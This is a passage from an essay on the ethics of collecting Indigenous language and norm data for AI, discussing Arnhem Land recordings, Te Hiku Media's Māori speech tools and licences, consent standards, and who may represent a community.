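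But the Inuit are an exception, and vernaculars are sometimes used outside family and village life. Charles Darwin University's *Language is power* (2026) reports the launch of a statement supporting more than 30 First Nations languages in the Top End, the northern part of Australia's Northern Territory, which includes Arnhem Land. The statement commits its supporters to bilingual education and community governance of languages. A language used in school may need written materials and software. Bird accepts that some local languages, such as Zulu, have institutional support for writing and schooling, and that this need not harm their local uses. He also mentions speakers of Nahuatl and Quechua in New York, who live far from where those languages developed.

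Others want to use technology to pass on what elders know. Christie's *Computer Databases and Aboriginal Knowledge* describes a workshop in Darwin where Larrakia women discussed putting their elders' knowledge in a database. A non-Indigenous researcher objected that such knowledge lives in country and in doing things there together, a view close to Bird's. The women replied that their elders were getting very old and that teenagers weren't interested in learning from them.

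Their reply is hard to answer from Kabulwarnamyo. A recording that relies on a resident to fill the gaps is only useful while such residents are alive, and Kamarrang is one of the few remaining speakers of his dialect. Bird answers that technology should support teaching between generations, and he has evidence that people there want this. When he asked Kamarrang and another man about their hopes for *kunwok*, the word for language, they talked about knowledge and children. But if the teenagers don't come, a fuller archive may be all that their own children have.

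Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026), in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, challenge the assumption that Aboriginal cultures must be static because they are ancient. Francis Woolagoodja is a traditional owner in the Dambimangari community of Western Australia. The Popular Science printing of the article, *AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, describes their proposed closed AI system. The community would govern it and endorse its sources, and people could explore their heritage by talking with it. Vaughan and Woolagoodja depart from Bird's preference for leaving interpretation to people, but they agree with him about control. Bird's case for local control is stronger than his case about which language the software should handle.

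### How much meaning stays behind

Bird gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Australian government's advice reached the Yolŋu, an Aboriginal people of Arnhem Land, as an instruction to "stand apart from each other". Many Yolŋu lived in overcrowded houses, where this was nearly useless and "stay in your family groups" would have made more sense. Yolŋu elders also objected that the authorities had picked one person to spread the news without letting the community discuss who should tell it and how. They said the advice addressed the biomedical body but neglected the "Yolŋu body", which includes a person's family and clan. Even a perfect translation would not have solved these problems.

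Still, people elsewhere can understand much of what the recordings mean. Yibarbuk's rule that outsiders should call him Bulanj out on the land is clear to a reader in Oslo, because he says where it applies and why. Bird transcribed all the tours and published extracts in a conference paper. He and Yibarbuk also photographed the stops so that learners could connect words with places, and Bird suggests a virtual tour. With pictures and explanations, some of the collection could be used elsewhere, although Bird writes that it "cannot meaningfully be made portable". The recordings stay at Kabulwarnamyo mainly because of an agreement with the people who made them, which would be a good enough reason even if every word made sense elsewhere.

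### Whether the contact language carries the norms

Bird's proposal is most practical for contact languages, but they also present a difficulty. He suggests that in an emergency, software need only translate between standard languages. People who know a regional variety can then translate the message into it, and bilingual residents can explain it in the vernacular. Information going the other way also tends to arrive in a contact language, which speech software may handle badly even if it is a kind of English.

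To learn about norms, a developer would have to rely on what people can and will say in the contact language. Bird and Yibarbuk's account gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Newcomers in Arnhem Land give instructions in English, residents nod, and both sides may leave with different ideas of what they agreed. Someone is sometimes injured as a result. People who rarely deal with outsiders may also speak the contact language least well, and would have to depend on more fluent neighbours to speak for them.

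Bird replies that meanings can survive a change of language. He cites research on Kriol, an English-based creole of northern Australia, whose speakers replaced most of the words of their ancestral languages with English-like ones but changed the meanings much less. An elder who says "work" in a contact language may therefore still have *durrkmirri* in mind, but an outsider or a model may recognise only the English word.

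Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, show what the proposal involves in practice. The team, from Google and two Australian universities, worked on speech recognition for Aboriginal English, a contact language that most Indigenous people in Australia speak. It has its own sounds, grammar, vocabulary and conversational norms. Direct questions can be awkward or offensive, and people may say "yes" to a non-Indigenous questioner without having fully understood. An interviewer with a list of direct questions would therefore break one of these norms and could collect misleading yeses. Researchers often use yarning instead, a form of conversation and storytelling that usually takes place in a group.

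Aboriginal English is also mainly oral and has no nationally agreed spelling. Bird describes most contact languages as varieties of institutional languages, with standard spelling and formal education behind them. That description fits standard English much better than the English people speak at Kabulwarnamyo. A developer who switches to a contact language may therefore still face many of the same problems, including stigma, because outsiders often mistake Aboriginal English for bad English.

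Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that Indigenous people should be able to use whichever of their language varieties they prefer. For value elicitation, this is a better policy than always using the contact language. A speaker might explain a rule about visitors in English and then switch to Kunwinjku to explain one about kin, so the collector would need someone who can follow both languages.

One reviewer asked Bird and Yibarbuk what would happen where newcomers and residents share no language. They replied that it is a mistake to expect research in one place to generalise in that way, and that the broader lesson is to start from the community's own concerns. This is a reasonable defence of their study, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question, and anyone who wants to apply the proposal to thousands of communities will have to answer it.

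### What a private recording can't do

Developers can't train a model on recordings they never receive. If a chatbot gives someone in Sydney a wrong answer about how to behave on a visit to Arnhem Land, the tours won't correct it.

Bird doesn't regard this as a failure, because he never meant the tours to improve a general model. He and Yibarbuk contrast a design in which people supply data to make a machine more capable with one in which a simple machine helps people become more capable. The tours follow the second design, and the learner is a newly arrived nurse or teacher. Bird imagines a phone app that would detect where a learner is standing, estimate their level and suggest suitable words.

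*AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*, a July 2026 Pursuit article by three Australian researchers, instead calls for including Indigenous knowledge in the training of large language models, with consent and proper recognition. The knowledge could then reach far more users, but the people who consented would find it hard to control how the model used it afterwards.

Releasing the tour recordings would achieve little in any case. At 150 words a minute, a normal speed for English, 101 minutes of talk comes to about 15,000 words, or 1.5% of the million that Bird first wanted. Kunwinjku words each express more than English ones, so the true count is probably lower. A few rules stated clearly for outsiders, as in Yibarbuk's explanation of names, would be more useful to a developer. A community could keep its recordings private, publish the rules it chose in whatever language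 it liked, and revise or withdraw them later. Neither Bird nor Yibarbuk proposes this, but it fits their insistence that residents decide what newcomers learn.

### Yibarbuk's part, and the work since 2025

Bird and Yibarbuk wrote the joint paper in alternating passages by "Steven" and "Dean". Yibarbuk is a Gurrgoni man who speaks 16 languages, and he chaired the boards of both the school and the ranger organisation when they invited Bird to Kabulwarnamyo. He wanted outsiders to learn how to behave, and compares that training to a passport that lets them go anywhere and sit with people. He also changed Bird's methods. He did not want to listen to slow Kunwinjku, so he told Bird to speak English and add Kunwinjku words, and he thought short phone recordings were better than "when he was writing everything down in notebooks".

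Bird alone wrote the papers that make the wider argument about 6,500 languages in its fullest form. In 2020 he acknowledged that he did not speak for his Indigenous advisers and had not found a way to write with one. His joint paper with Yibarbuk does endorse contact languages as the natural target for speech recognition and translation. But in his passages Yibarbuk writes about names, visitors, children and the land, not about what developers should do elsewhere in the world.

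Their shared research grant ran from 2019 to 2023, and Bird lists no joint publication with Yibarbuk after 2024. Bird has since kept to the same general view. University of Iceland's *Fjölbreytt málsamfélög, máltækni og gervigreind* (2026) announces a lecture in which he places vernaculars alongside institutional languages, rather than ranking them as less developed, and argues for different technology for each. In 2025 he and Hlaváčková published a study of a card game that teaches about food. University of Melbourne's *AI and Indigenous Languages* describes another current project, organised with Bird, to find a course between "naive acceptance and outright refusal" of AI.

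He now works with Ian Gumbula, a Yolŋu elder, qualified teacher and doctoral student, according to the Australian Linguistic Society's *Confirmed Plenary Speakers*. Their project on climate communication runs from 2024 to 2027 and involves Aboriginal communities, engineers and Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. It aims to use AI to design weather messages that make sense across cultures, and to use Indigenous knowledge to make predictions more accurate. Unlike the tours, this will require taking knowledge away from the place it came from.

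## Te Hiku Media and community control of Māori speech data

The Kabulwarnamyo recordings stay out of AI models. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has instead trained speech software on its people's voices and tried to keep control of the recordings and the software. The charity began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five tribes. It aims to revive the Māori language and does not collect norms for AI. But its archive holds decades of conversation with elders, and a developer who wanted to learn norms from such recordings would face the same questions about consent and control.

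Māori has more written material than Kunwinjku, because people have been writing it since the early 1800s. But governments suppressed the language for generations, and today it has few speakers and little transcribed speech from which to build software.

### From cassettes to speech recognition

Te Hiku's staff recorded elders for radio programmes and at community meetings. According to Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and confirmed that the station's purpose was to pass on the Māori spoken in their region. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that they also agreed to put the stories online instead of leaving them on cassettes in boxes. Online access mattered because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the Far North. Global platforms required users to sign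 over some rights to their uploads, so Te Hiku built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). It holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century.

Transcribing all this by hand was too slow, so Te Hiku decided to automate it. Speech software learns from recordings matched with their exact words, and one easy way to get these is to have people read prewritten sentences aloud. Te Hiku explained its purpose to elders and recorded them reading phrases. It then ran a ten-day public campaign in which more than 2,500 volunteers signed up and read over 200,000 phrases. This produced more than 300 hours of speech, or roughly seven minutes per person.

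Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training material later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and that the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku measured the error rate on sentences it had chosen itself. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips and some of the software, reports accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

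In one case, the team held back a model even though its error rate had improved. In the Far North, many native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *whakarongo* (listen) as "hakarongo", but everyone spells it with "wh". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly. The new one sometimes spelled them as they were pronounced, and turned *whakamua* (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua". The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had trained the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the overall error rate further.

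At Te Hiku, two or three language specialists review each model alongside three or four engineers, and a model isn't released until the specialists are satisfied. A company that looked only at the average score would have released a model that misspelled the speech of the five tribes that own the station. The specialists did accept another fault, confusion between the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because either word was grammatical. The tribes don't vote on each release, so their control depends on the specialists' judgement.

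Te Hiku now offers Kaituhi, an online transcription service, and Rongo, a pronunciation app, and it lets outside developers use its speech tools through the Papa Reo service. The community owns its recordings, but the work still depends on state funding, which is less secure. A government science fund is paying for Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). In 2026, The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news* reported that the network of tribal radio stations, which Te Hiku's chief executive Peter-Lucas Jones chairs, had considered suing over a possible loss of government funding.

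### What the guardianship licence allows

Te Hiku controls its tools through what it calls a Kaitiakitanga licence, with a separate version for each tool. The word comes from *kaitiaki*, roughly "guardian". Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and says that any benefit from them must go back to the people they came from.

| Tool | Guardian of the user's recordings | Permitted uses | Banned uses |
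|---|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo, for developers | Whoever submits them | Uses that fit Māori customs and values | Surveillance, tracking, building Māori datasets, mining Māori data |
| Kaituhi, for transcription | Whoever uploads them | Transcription, and sharing within the uploader's organisation | Building Māori datasets or language models |
| Rongo, for pronunciation | Te Hiku, if the learner chooses to share them | Improving Te Hiku's models, and Māori-led research on pronunciation | Anything that conflicts with Māori values or doesn't serve the language |

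Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media remains guardian of the software and may grant access to people whose intentions fit *tikanga* (Māori customs and protocols). Before getting access, developers must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the software for banned purposes (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Judging requests by *tikanga* lets Te Hiku refuse harmful uses that nobody foresaw, but makes it hard for developers to predict what Te Hiku will accept. Te Hiku calls the licence a "living license" and says it will change as needed.

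Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, a family that uploads a grandmother's interview can get a transcript without giving Te Hiku any rights in the recording. The family can choose to let Te Hiku use the recording to improve the service. The Rongo app processes a learner's speech on the phone and sends nothing to Te Hiku unless the learner decides to share it. According to Te Hiku Media, learners who share hand over guardianship of the recording, their scores and their progress in the app.

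According to the licences, Te Hiku doesn't publish everything because most Māori lack the resources to benefit from open data, so publishing it would mainly help people who already have money and computers. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly warns that foreign companies will make money from Māori data and "sell it back to our own people". Other groups need permission to copy the licence, but Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) links to a guide to writing their own.

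### Whisper's 1,381 hours

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. The Māori audio is 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its ten-day campaign.

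Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on behalf of Te Hiku's Papa Reo project in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Their main questions, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2023), were where OpenAI had got Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to make something from the data and release the result to everyone.

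OpenAI's audio came from the web, but the published totals don't identify the recordings or the speakers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any came from Te Hiku. The Māori total may also include some speech in other languages, because sorting this much audio requires software, which sometimes misidentifies the language.

Someone who posts an elder's interview so that relatives can hear it hasn't agreed to let a company build software from it, and the elder may have agreed to even less. The recordings OpenAI used were already public, and Māori speakers can use Whisper free of charge, but neither fact shows that the people involved consented.

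Speech recognition also affects what other models can learn. A text-based language model can make little use of a recording of an elder explaining how to treat guests until somebody transcribes it. Te Hiku's 1,000 hours of native speakers would come to about nine million words at 150 words a minute, and accurate software could transcribe them in days. Spoken norms used to be protected from large-scale copying because transcribing them took so much work. Te Hiku's own software removes that protection too, which may be one reason Te Hiku forbids people to build datasets with it.

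### Consent and data rules, and whom they bind

Free, prior and informed consent is a standard for dealing with Indigenous peoples as groups. Consent is free if nobody has pressured the people giving it, prior if they can decide before the work begins, and informed if they know what the project will do, who will profit and what could go wrong. They must also be able to refuse. A speech project that follows this standard can't rely only on each speaker's signed form, because an elder may be telling a story that belongs to a whole clan.

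Te Hiku's dealings with the public broadcaster RNZ show how this can work. RNZ wanted to let Te Hiku train its tools on old radio recordings, and the two signed an outline agreement in December 2023. Ngā Taonga, the archive that looks after the recordings, then consulted Māori through an online meeting and direct talks with individuals and tribes. The three organisations agreed that nobody would profit from the access and that Te Hiku would receive only unrestricted material that RNZ had already broadcast. They also ruled out any other reuse and arranged to review whether the tools had improved on dialects and on names no longer in use. Many of the speakers must have died before anyone could ask them about AI, so consulting their descendants was the closest substitute.

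The standard appears in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their traditional knowledge and oral traditions, and their intellectual property in them. Article 11 requires states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without free, prior and informed consent. But the Declaration is not a treaty, and it addresses states rather than companies. A company that ignores it may damage its reputation, but a court can act only if the company has broken a national law or a contract.

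The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 for anyone who handles Indigenous data. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a project should produce something the community can use, and the community's own institutions should decide who gets access to the data. Those who hold the data should account for how they use it and help the community build its own skills. They should also judge harms, including those from later uses, by the community's values. The principles have no legal force unless a contract or a funder's conditions include them.

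In New Zealand, the Treaty of Waitangi (1840) upholds Māori authority over *taonga*, or treasures, and many Māori count data among these. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) describes a framework for Māori data in AI that tribal leaders want government agencies to adopt. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* calls for Māori data sovereignty to be part of any national approach to AI. Kukutai notes, however, that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective rights.

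| Rule | Whom it addresses | Does it bind a company in law? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration, including its consent standard | States | Only where national law puts it into effect |
| CARE principles | Anyone handling Indigenous data | Only through a contract or a funder's conditions |
| Treaty of Waitangi | New Zealand's government | Not directly |
| Tribal leaders' AI framework | Government agencies | No |
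| Te Hiku's signed agreement | Whoever signs it | Yes |
| Copyright and privacy law | Companies, among others | Yes, but it protects particular works and identifiable people, not a people's shared knowledge |

A company that wants to treat a community fairly can therefore sign a contract that makes the voluntary principles binding. Without one, the community mostly has to rely on the company's goodwill.

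On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, met in New York with Indigenous leaders, companies and researchers, according to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026). Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group, helped convene the meeting. Participants discussed data commons, in which communities jointly set the terms for access to their language and cultural data. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* announces a six-month programme that will train five or six Indigenous-led projects to develop such commons.

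A commons might help communities too small to run servers or pay lawyers, and a company could negotiate with one body instead of fifty villages. But members would have to agree on whether one village could veto a use that the others wanted. The meeting produced no binding rules, and AIthropology Lab points out that a technology company took part alongside the communities that are supposed to set its terms.

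### Five questions for detecting extraction

One can test whether any project is extractive by asking who requested it, who can stop it, who is paid, who can use the result, and whether people can withdraw consent once a model is trained.

A Google project offers a useful comparison with Te Hiku and Whisper. In July 2026, Google Maps introduced a voice for New Zealand that pronounces Māori place names correctly in English sentences. Google worked with experts from Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, and used public data on place names, according to its article *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*. The Commission says Māori remained guardians of the language throughout, according to Waatea News' *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*.

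| | Te Hiku's tools | Whisper | Google Maps voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | The station, whose elders had set its purpose | OpenAI | Unclear, though Māori had complained about the old pronunciation |
| Who can stop it? | Te Hiku, on its language specialists' advice | Nobody, now that others have copies | Google |
| Who is paid? | Te Hiku's staff; the phrase readers were volunteers | No known payment to Māori speakers | Unclear |
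| Who can use the result? | The public can use the apps; developers must sign an agreement | Anyone who can run it | People who use Google Maps |
| Can people withdraw consent? | Te Hiku could retrain its models, but Rongo's licence sets out no procedure | No known consent to withdraw | Unclear |

The power to stop a project matters most, because a community that has it can bargain over everything else. It is also easy to check for by asking whether anyone has ever used it, and Te Hiku's specialists have. DRIVEN Car Guide's *Google Maps employs AI to create Kiwi voice that speaks te reo* reports a long-term plan for a guardianship group that would give Māori researchers and communities access to Google's data. Nobody can say how much control that group has until it exists and can refuse something.

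Payment is a weaker sign of community control. Samiksha's workers were paid but had little say over the result, whereas Te Hiku's volunteers gave their time to an organisation that belongs to the tribes. Whisper is the easiest of the three to access, since a Māori programmer can download it without asking anyone. This access is a benefit, but a small one for people who have no use for a speech recogniser and never agreed to help make it.

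The community had a larger role in starting *Vavanagi*, a platform for Hula, than in starting Te Hiku's work. Hula is a language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. *Vavanagi* (2026) reports that the community itself initiated, designed and built the platform, and governs its data. Elders lead the review of translations. The paper also proposes a five-level scale of community involvement, from consultation to full governance. The scale can help identify projects that call themselves "community-led" but have only consulted people, though it doesn't cover who profits.

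Suppose a company interviews 200 villagers about their marriage norms, with everyone's consent and for good pay. It uses the interviews to improve a chatbot that doesn't work in their language, and it promises to delete the files on request but not to change the model. The project is extractive even though the pay is fair, because the villagers didn't ask for it and can't stop it, use it or undo it. It would be much less extractive if the village had chosen the topics, could veto the final record and received a version of the chatbot that answered aloud in its own language.

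### Taking back a recording after training

If a speaker withdraws consent before training, the developer can simply delete the recording. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to fit all the examples, so each recording slightly affects many of those numbers. No part of the finished model corresponds to one person's voice, and deleting the recording after training doesn't change the model.

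The sure way to remove a recording from a model is to retrain the model without it. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, mmitchell asked OpenAI to work with Māori on how others may use their data, and then to retrain and re-release Whisper without the Māori speech. Someone replied that the request was on the page for an English-only version of Whisper and pointed to the multilingual one. Even if OpenAI agreed, people who had already downloaded the old model could keep using it. Researchers are also developing machine unlearning methods, which alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. These methods need less computation than retraining, but it is hard to prove that they have removed everything.

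A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. Te Hiku could leave a volunteer's seven minutes of speech out of the next version, and probably nobody would notice. Removing the recordings of many speakers from one region would be harder, because the software might start misspelling their dialect again. Some of their neighbours might want to keep software that works, so one person's withdrawal can leave others worse off.

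For norms, a developer can often avoid the problem by keeping a community's statements in a separate collection that the chatbot searches when a relevant question comes up, instead of training on them. If the community removes a statement, the chatbot can no longer find it, though copies of earlier answers may survive. A consent form should explain which method the developer will use, because "you may withdraw at any time" means much less once an interview has been used for training. If the developer plans to train on the interviews, the form should give the last date on which people can withdraw and keep their interviews out.

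### What strict control costs

Tight control may keep a language out of products its speakers use every day. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice in Māori is likely to get a worse answer if developers can't use the best recordings, and may switch to English. Te Hiku doesn't want Māori left out. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Jones called it unacceptable that global companies still lagged in Māori pronunciation. But Te Hiku has turned down offers from companies, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, and Jones thinks Māori should decide whether Apple's Siri speaks their language.

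Google's new voice shows that a company can improve the Māori in a major product without taking over a tribal archive. But place names are an easy case, because they are limited in number and a public body already publishes a list. A chatbot that could discuss family obligations in Māori would need far more data. Companies can negotiate for access, as RNZ did when it planned to build Papa Reo into its work. Some researchers at Google also favour this approach. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) think such models could help to preserve languages, but only if the people who speak them are actively involved.

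Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Te Hiku can sue a developer who signs its agreement and then breaks it, but the agreement doesn't bind a company that copies recordings from the web without signing. Te Hiku might have a copyright claim, but it would have to discover the copying, probably without access to the company's training data, and pay for a lawsuit abroad. Strict terms can therefore put a company that asks for permission and is refused at a disadvantage to one that takes the recordings without permission.

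For this reason, keeping the data secure protects it more than the wording of the licence does. Te Hiku doesn't release its training data, and developers who send audio to its software don't receive the recordings it was trained on. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) identifies collaborators' passwords as a weak point and recommends a second login check. None of this protects programmes already broadcast on the radio, which anybody could have recorded.

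Security also costs money. *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice whose developer, Keegan, wants three tribes, not his university, to be its guardians. A Wellington company donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

Some Māori would object even to a secure, well-funded system under tribal control. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru argues that voice recognition of Māori is colonisation no matter who builds it. He believes that old people avoided recorders because of warnings in traditional stories against capturing the voice. He also criticises Māori who charge for dictionaries or keep new vocabulary to themselves. The elders who met in 2013 took a different view of recording. Te Hiku's licence can't resolve that disagreement because it applies only after someone has decided to record.

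## Who may speak for a community, and what authority its norms have

Projects that collect norms for AI tend to skip the question of whether anyone should record them at all, because their organisers take it as obvious that leaving a community out is worse than including it. The argument behind this usually goes something like this:

1. AI systems affect these communities.
2. The people a system affects should have a say in how it behaves.
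3. Having a say means having their norms represented in the system.
4. Their norms are unwritten, so somebody has to collect them.

The first two steps of the argument need only small corrections. It is weakest where it goes from having a say to having one's norms in the system.

### From being affected to being recorded

Chatbots can affect a community that never uses them. A nurse new to a village may ask one how to speak to a patient's family, and the office that handles the villagers' land claims may use one to summarise their letters. For *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people how they come across AI in daily life. Carlson and Worrell treat AI as part of a wider system that shapes how people and institutions deal with one another, and they object to the assumption that everyone will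 inevitably adopt it. Chatbots probably affect people who don't use them in most places to some degree, but it would be sensible to find out how much before sending interviewers.

Being affected by a decision doesn't by itself entitle someone to a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that if four men propose to a woman, her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. The principle that affected people should have a say is more plausible when a decision is imposed on them and touches their rights or livelihoods. Many legal systems already apply something like it. Townsend and Lupin (2021) explain in *Representation and Epistemic Violence* that governments must often consult Indigenous and rural communities before approving a policy or project, and that they owe this to the community as a body as well as to its members. A company that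 releases a chatbot usually has no such legal duty, so the claim that it should give affected communities a say is a moral one.

Suppose a health department wants to put a chatbot in a village clinic. The villagers could have a say by refusing it, or by accepting it but deciding which questions it may answer, when it must send people to the nurse, and who can switch it off. They could also ask the department to leave them alone. They could do any of this without explaining their norms, such as how a daughter-in-law ought to behave.

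Some theories of sovereignty and representation support a community's wish to be left alone. The Standing Rock Sioux scholar Vine Deloria Jr understood sovereignty as cultural integrity, self-determination and non-interference, according to UBC Faculty of Arts' *Indigenous data stewardship stands against extractivist AI*. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi argues that representatives can sometimes serve people best by staying away from a meeting, keeping silent or blocking a decision. The conclusions of UNESCO's New York meeting, published in October 2026 and summarised by AIthropology Lab, go beyond inclusion and call for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of design. A community could use that power to refuse inclusion.

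There is still a case for the third step. A community can use a veto to stop a bad chatbot but not to get a good one, and the veto also binds villagers who wanted the chatbot. Whatever the village decided about the clinic, a young mother with a phone can use a commercial chatbot, whose advice will be based on other people's norms. A model can also still answer questions about a community that has been left alone. Collecting norms therefore makes sense where members want advice that fits their lives. A community that only wants to limit a system's power over it doesn't have to hand over its norms.

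Even where people want advice that fits their norms, a developer may not need to collect those norms in advance. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue that what a value means in practice depends on the situation, and they want systems to adapt during use. A chatbot could ask the young mother who else in her family will have a part in the decision and work from her answer, so nobody would have to state the norm for the whole village. This won't capture tacit norms, but it could help a lot with everyday advice.

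### Chosen, similar or accepted

When a community does want its norms collected, somebody has to state them. The usual starting point for deciding who should do so is Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book on representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises the four ways Pitkin distinguished of standing for other people. A representative may have those people's authorisation and be accountable to them, resemble them, serve as a symbol they accept, or act in their interests. One person can do well on one of these and badly on another.

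A village without elections can still hold its representatives accountable. Jane Mansbridge distinguishes punishing a representative, for example by voting them out, from having the representative explain what they did and why. She thinks people can rely mostly on explanation if they choose someone who already wants what they want. This suits a small oral community fairly well, because people who can't vote an elder out can still ask him at the next funeral what he told the researchers. He can explain what came of it only if the researchers have told him how they used what he said.

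Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that to represent people is to make a claim about them. Someone describes a group, presents themselves or somebody else as fit to speak for the group as described, and waits to see whether the audience accepts the claim. Members of the group can answer "who are you to tell me what I want?", but only if they hear the claim. If a developer's dataset describes a village in English and is stored on a server abroad, the villagers have no chance to reject it, and the only audience is the developer.

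These tests give different results for an elder, a campaign group and a paid annotator.

| | Did the community choose them? | Do they resemble its members? | Can members reject what they claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | Often, by custom, though perhaps not to discuss AI | In language and way of life, but not in age and perhaps not in sex | Yes, if they dare to contradict an elder |
| Campaign group | Seldom, unless villagers elect its leaders | It depends on the staff | Yes, if it reports back in a language they use |
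| Paid annotator | No, a company hired them | In whatever categories the company recruited by | Hardly ever, since they don't see the ratings |

An elder's authority usually has limits. Townsend and Lupin note that a group may authorise someone to speak only in certain settings and on certain subjects, so a man everyone trusts on land and ceremony may have no standing to speak about contraception. A campaign group is often best at representing people's interests. For example, a women's organisation in the state capital may argue very well for village women it has never met, but its statements can't be treated as the women's own.

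An annotator gives her own opinion as a member of the group, and becomes its spokesperson only when a developer writes "this community finds the answer rude". Townsend and Lupin describe how this feels, using Elizabeth Ganter's interviews with Aboriginal civil servants in Australia. One, whom Ganter calls Jay, kept telling colleagues to go and ask Aboriginal people themselves. They went on treating his opinions as the Aboriginal view, and eventually he met such questions with a blank face. An annotator who has to choose between "yes", "somewhat" and "no" can't even decline to answer in that way. A developer could easily add the option "this isn't mine to say".

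Philosophers disagree about whether Jay was a representative. Wendy Salkin holds that an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating them as one, even if that person doesn't know it or want it. Townsend and Lupin reply that this gives audiences too much power, because a government could then get a community's consent by talking only to people who were ready to give it. They set three conditions: the group must authorise the speaker, the speaker must mean to speak for the group, and the audience must recognise this. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Salkin is describing an influence that people do acquire, and she proposes a separate test of when it is permissible to confer it. The three conditions are the better guide to whether a community has agreed to something.

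In consultations on a United Nations forest programme, the organisers decided who would represent communities. In Uganda, the organisers divided people into "communities" of smallholders, bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, and invited "representatives" who had no mandate from anyone. In Nigeria, the organisers invited villagers whom they considered typical. Typical villagers are a reasonable source of information about what villagers think, and a random sample would be a better one, but neither can consent for everybody else.

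This also shows that the argument for inclusion is ambiguous about what it means to represent a community. Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, distinguishes acting for people from portraying them as something. A lawyer acts for a client, while a painting might portray the client as a generous man. A dataset of norms, like the painting, only portrays. It can show a village as strict about travel or relaxed about debts, but it can't bargain, object or reconsider on the village's behalf, so a developer could portray a people's norms perfectly without giving them a say.

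### Speaking for others, and having the words

Accurate portrayals can do harm too. Alcoff (1991) asked in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* whether it is ever legitimate to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of Alcoff's opening examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about Native women in the first person, as if she were one of them. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for them to be heard, and she agreed. Another example is the first President Bush, who announced in 1989 that the Panamanian people had spoken, and then planned an invasion of Panama.

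Alcoff doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves. What anyone says affects how others see a group, and staying silent can mean abandoning people who need an ally. She recommends that people ask why they want to speak, how their position affects what their words will mean to listeners, whom they are accountable to, and what effects their words are likely to have.

An elder can usually say who they answer to, but may not have thought about what a rule will do once a chatbot repeats it to thousands of people. A campaign group should ask itself how far its funding explains its wish to speak. In the annotator's case, the company should answer most of the questions, because it wanted a statement about the community and she only wanted the work. Moving over is harder for a developer than it was for Cameron, who could stop writing such books, because a model will keep getting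 questions about the community. The nearest equivalent is to have the model say little and send people to somebody who knows.

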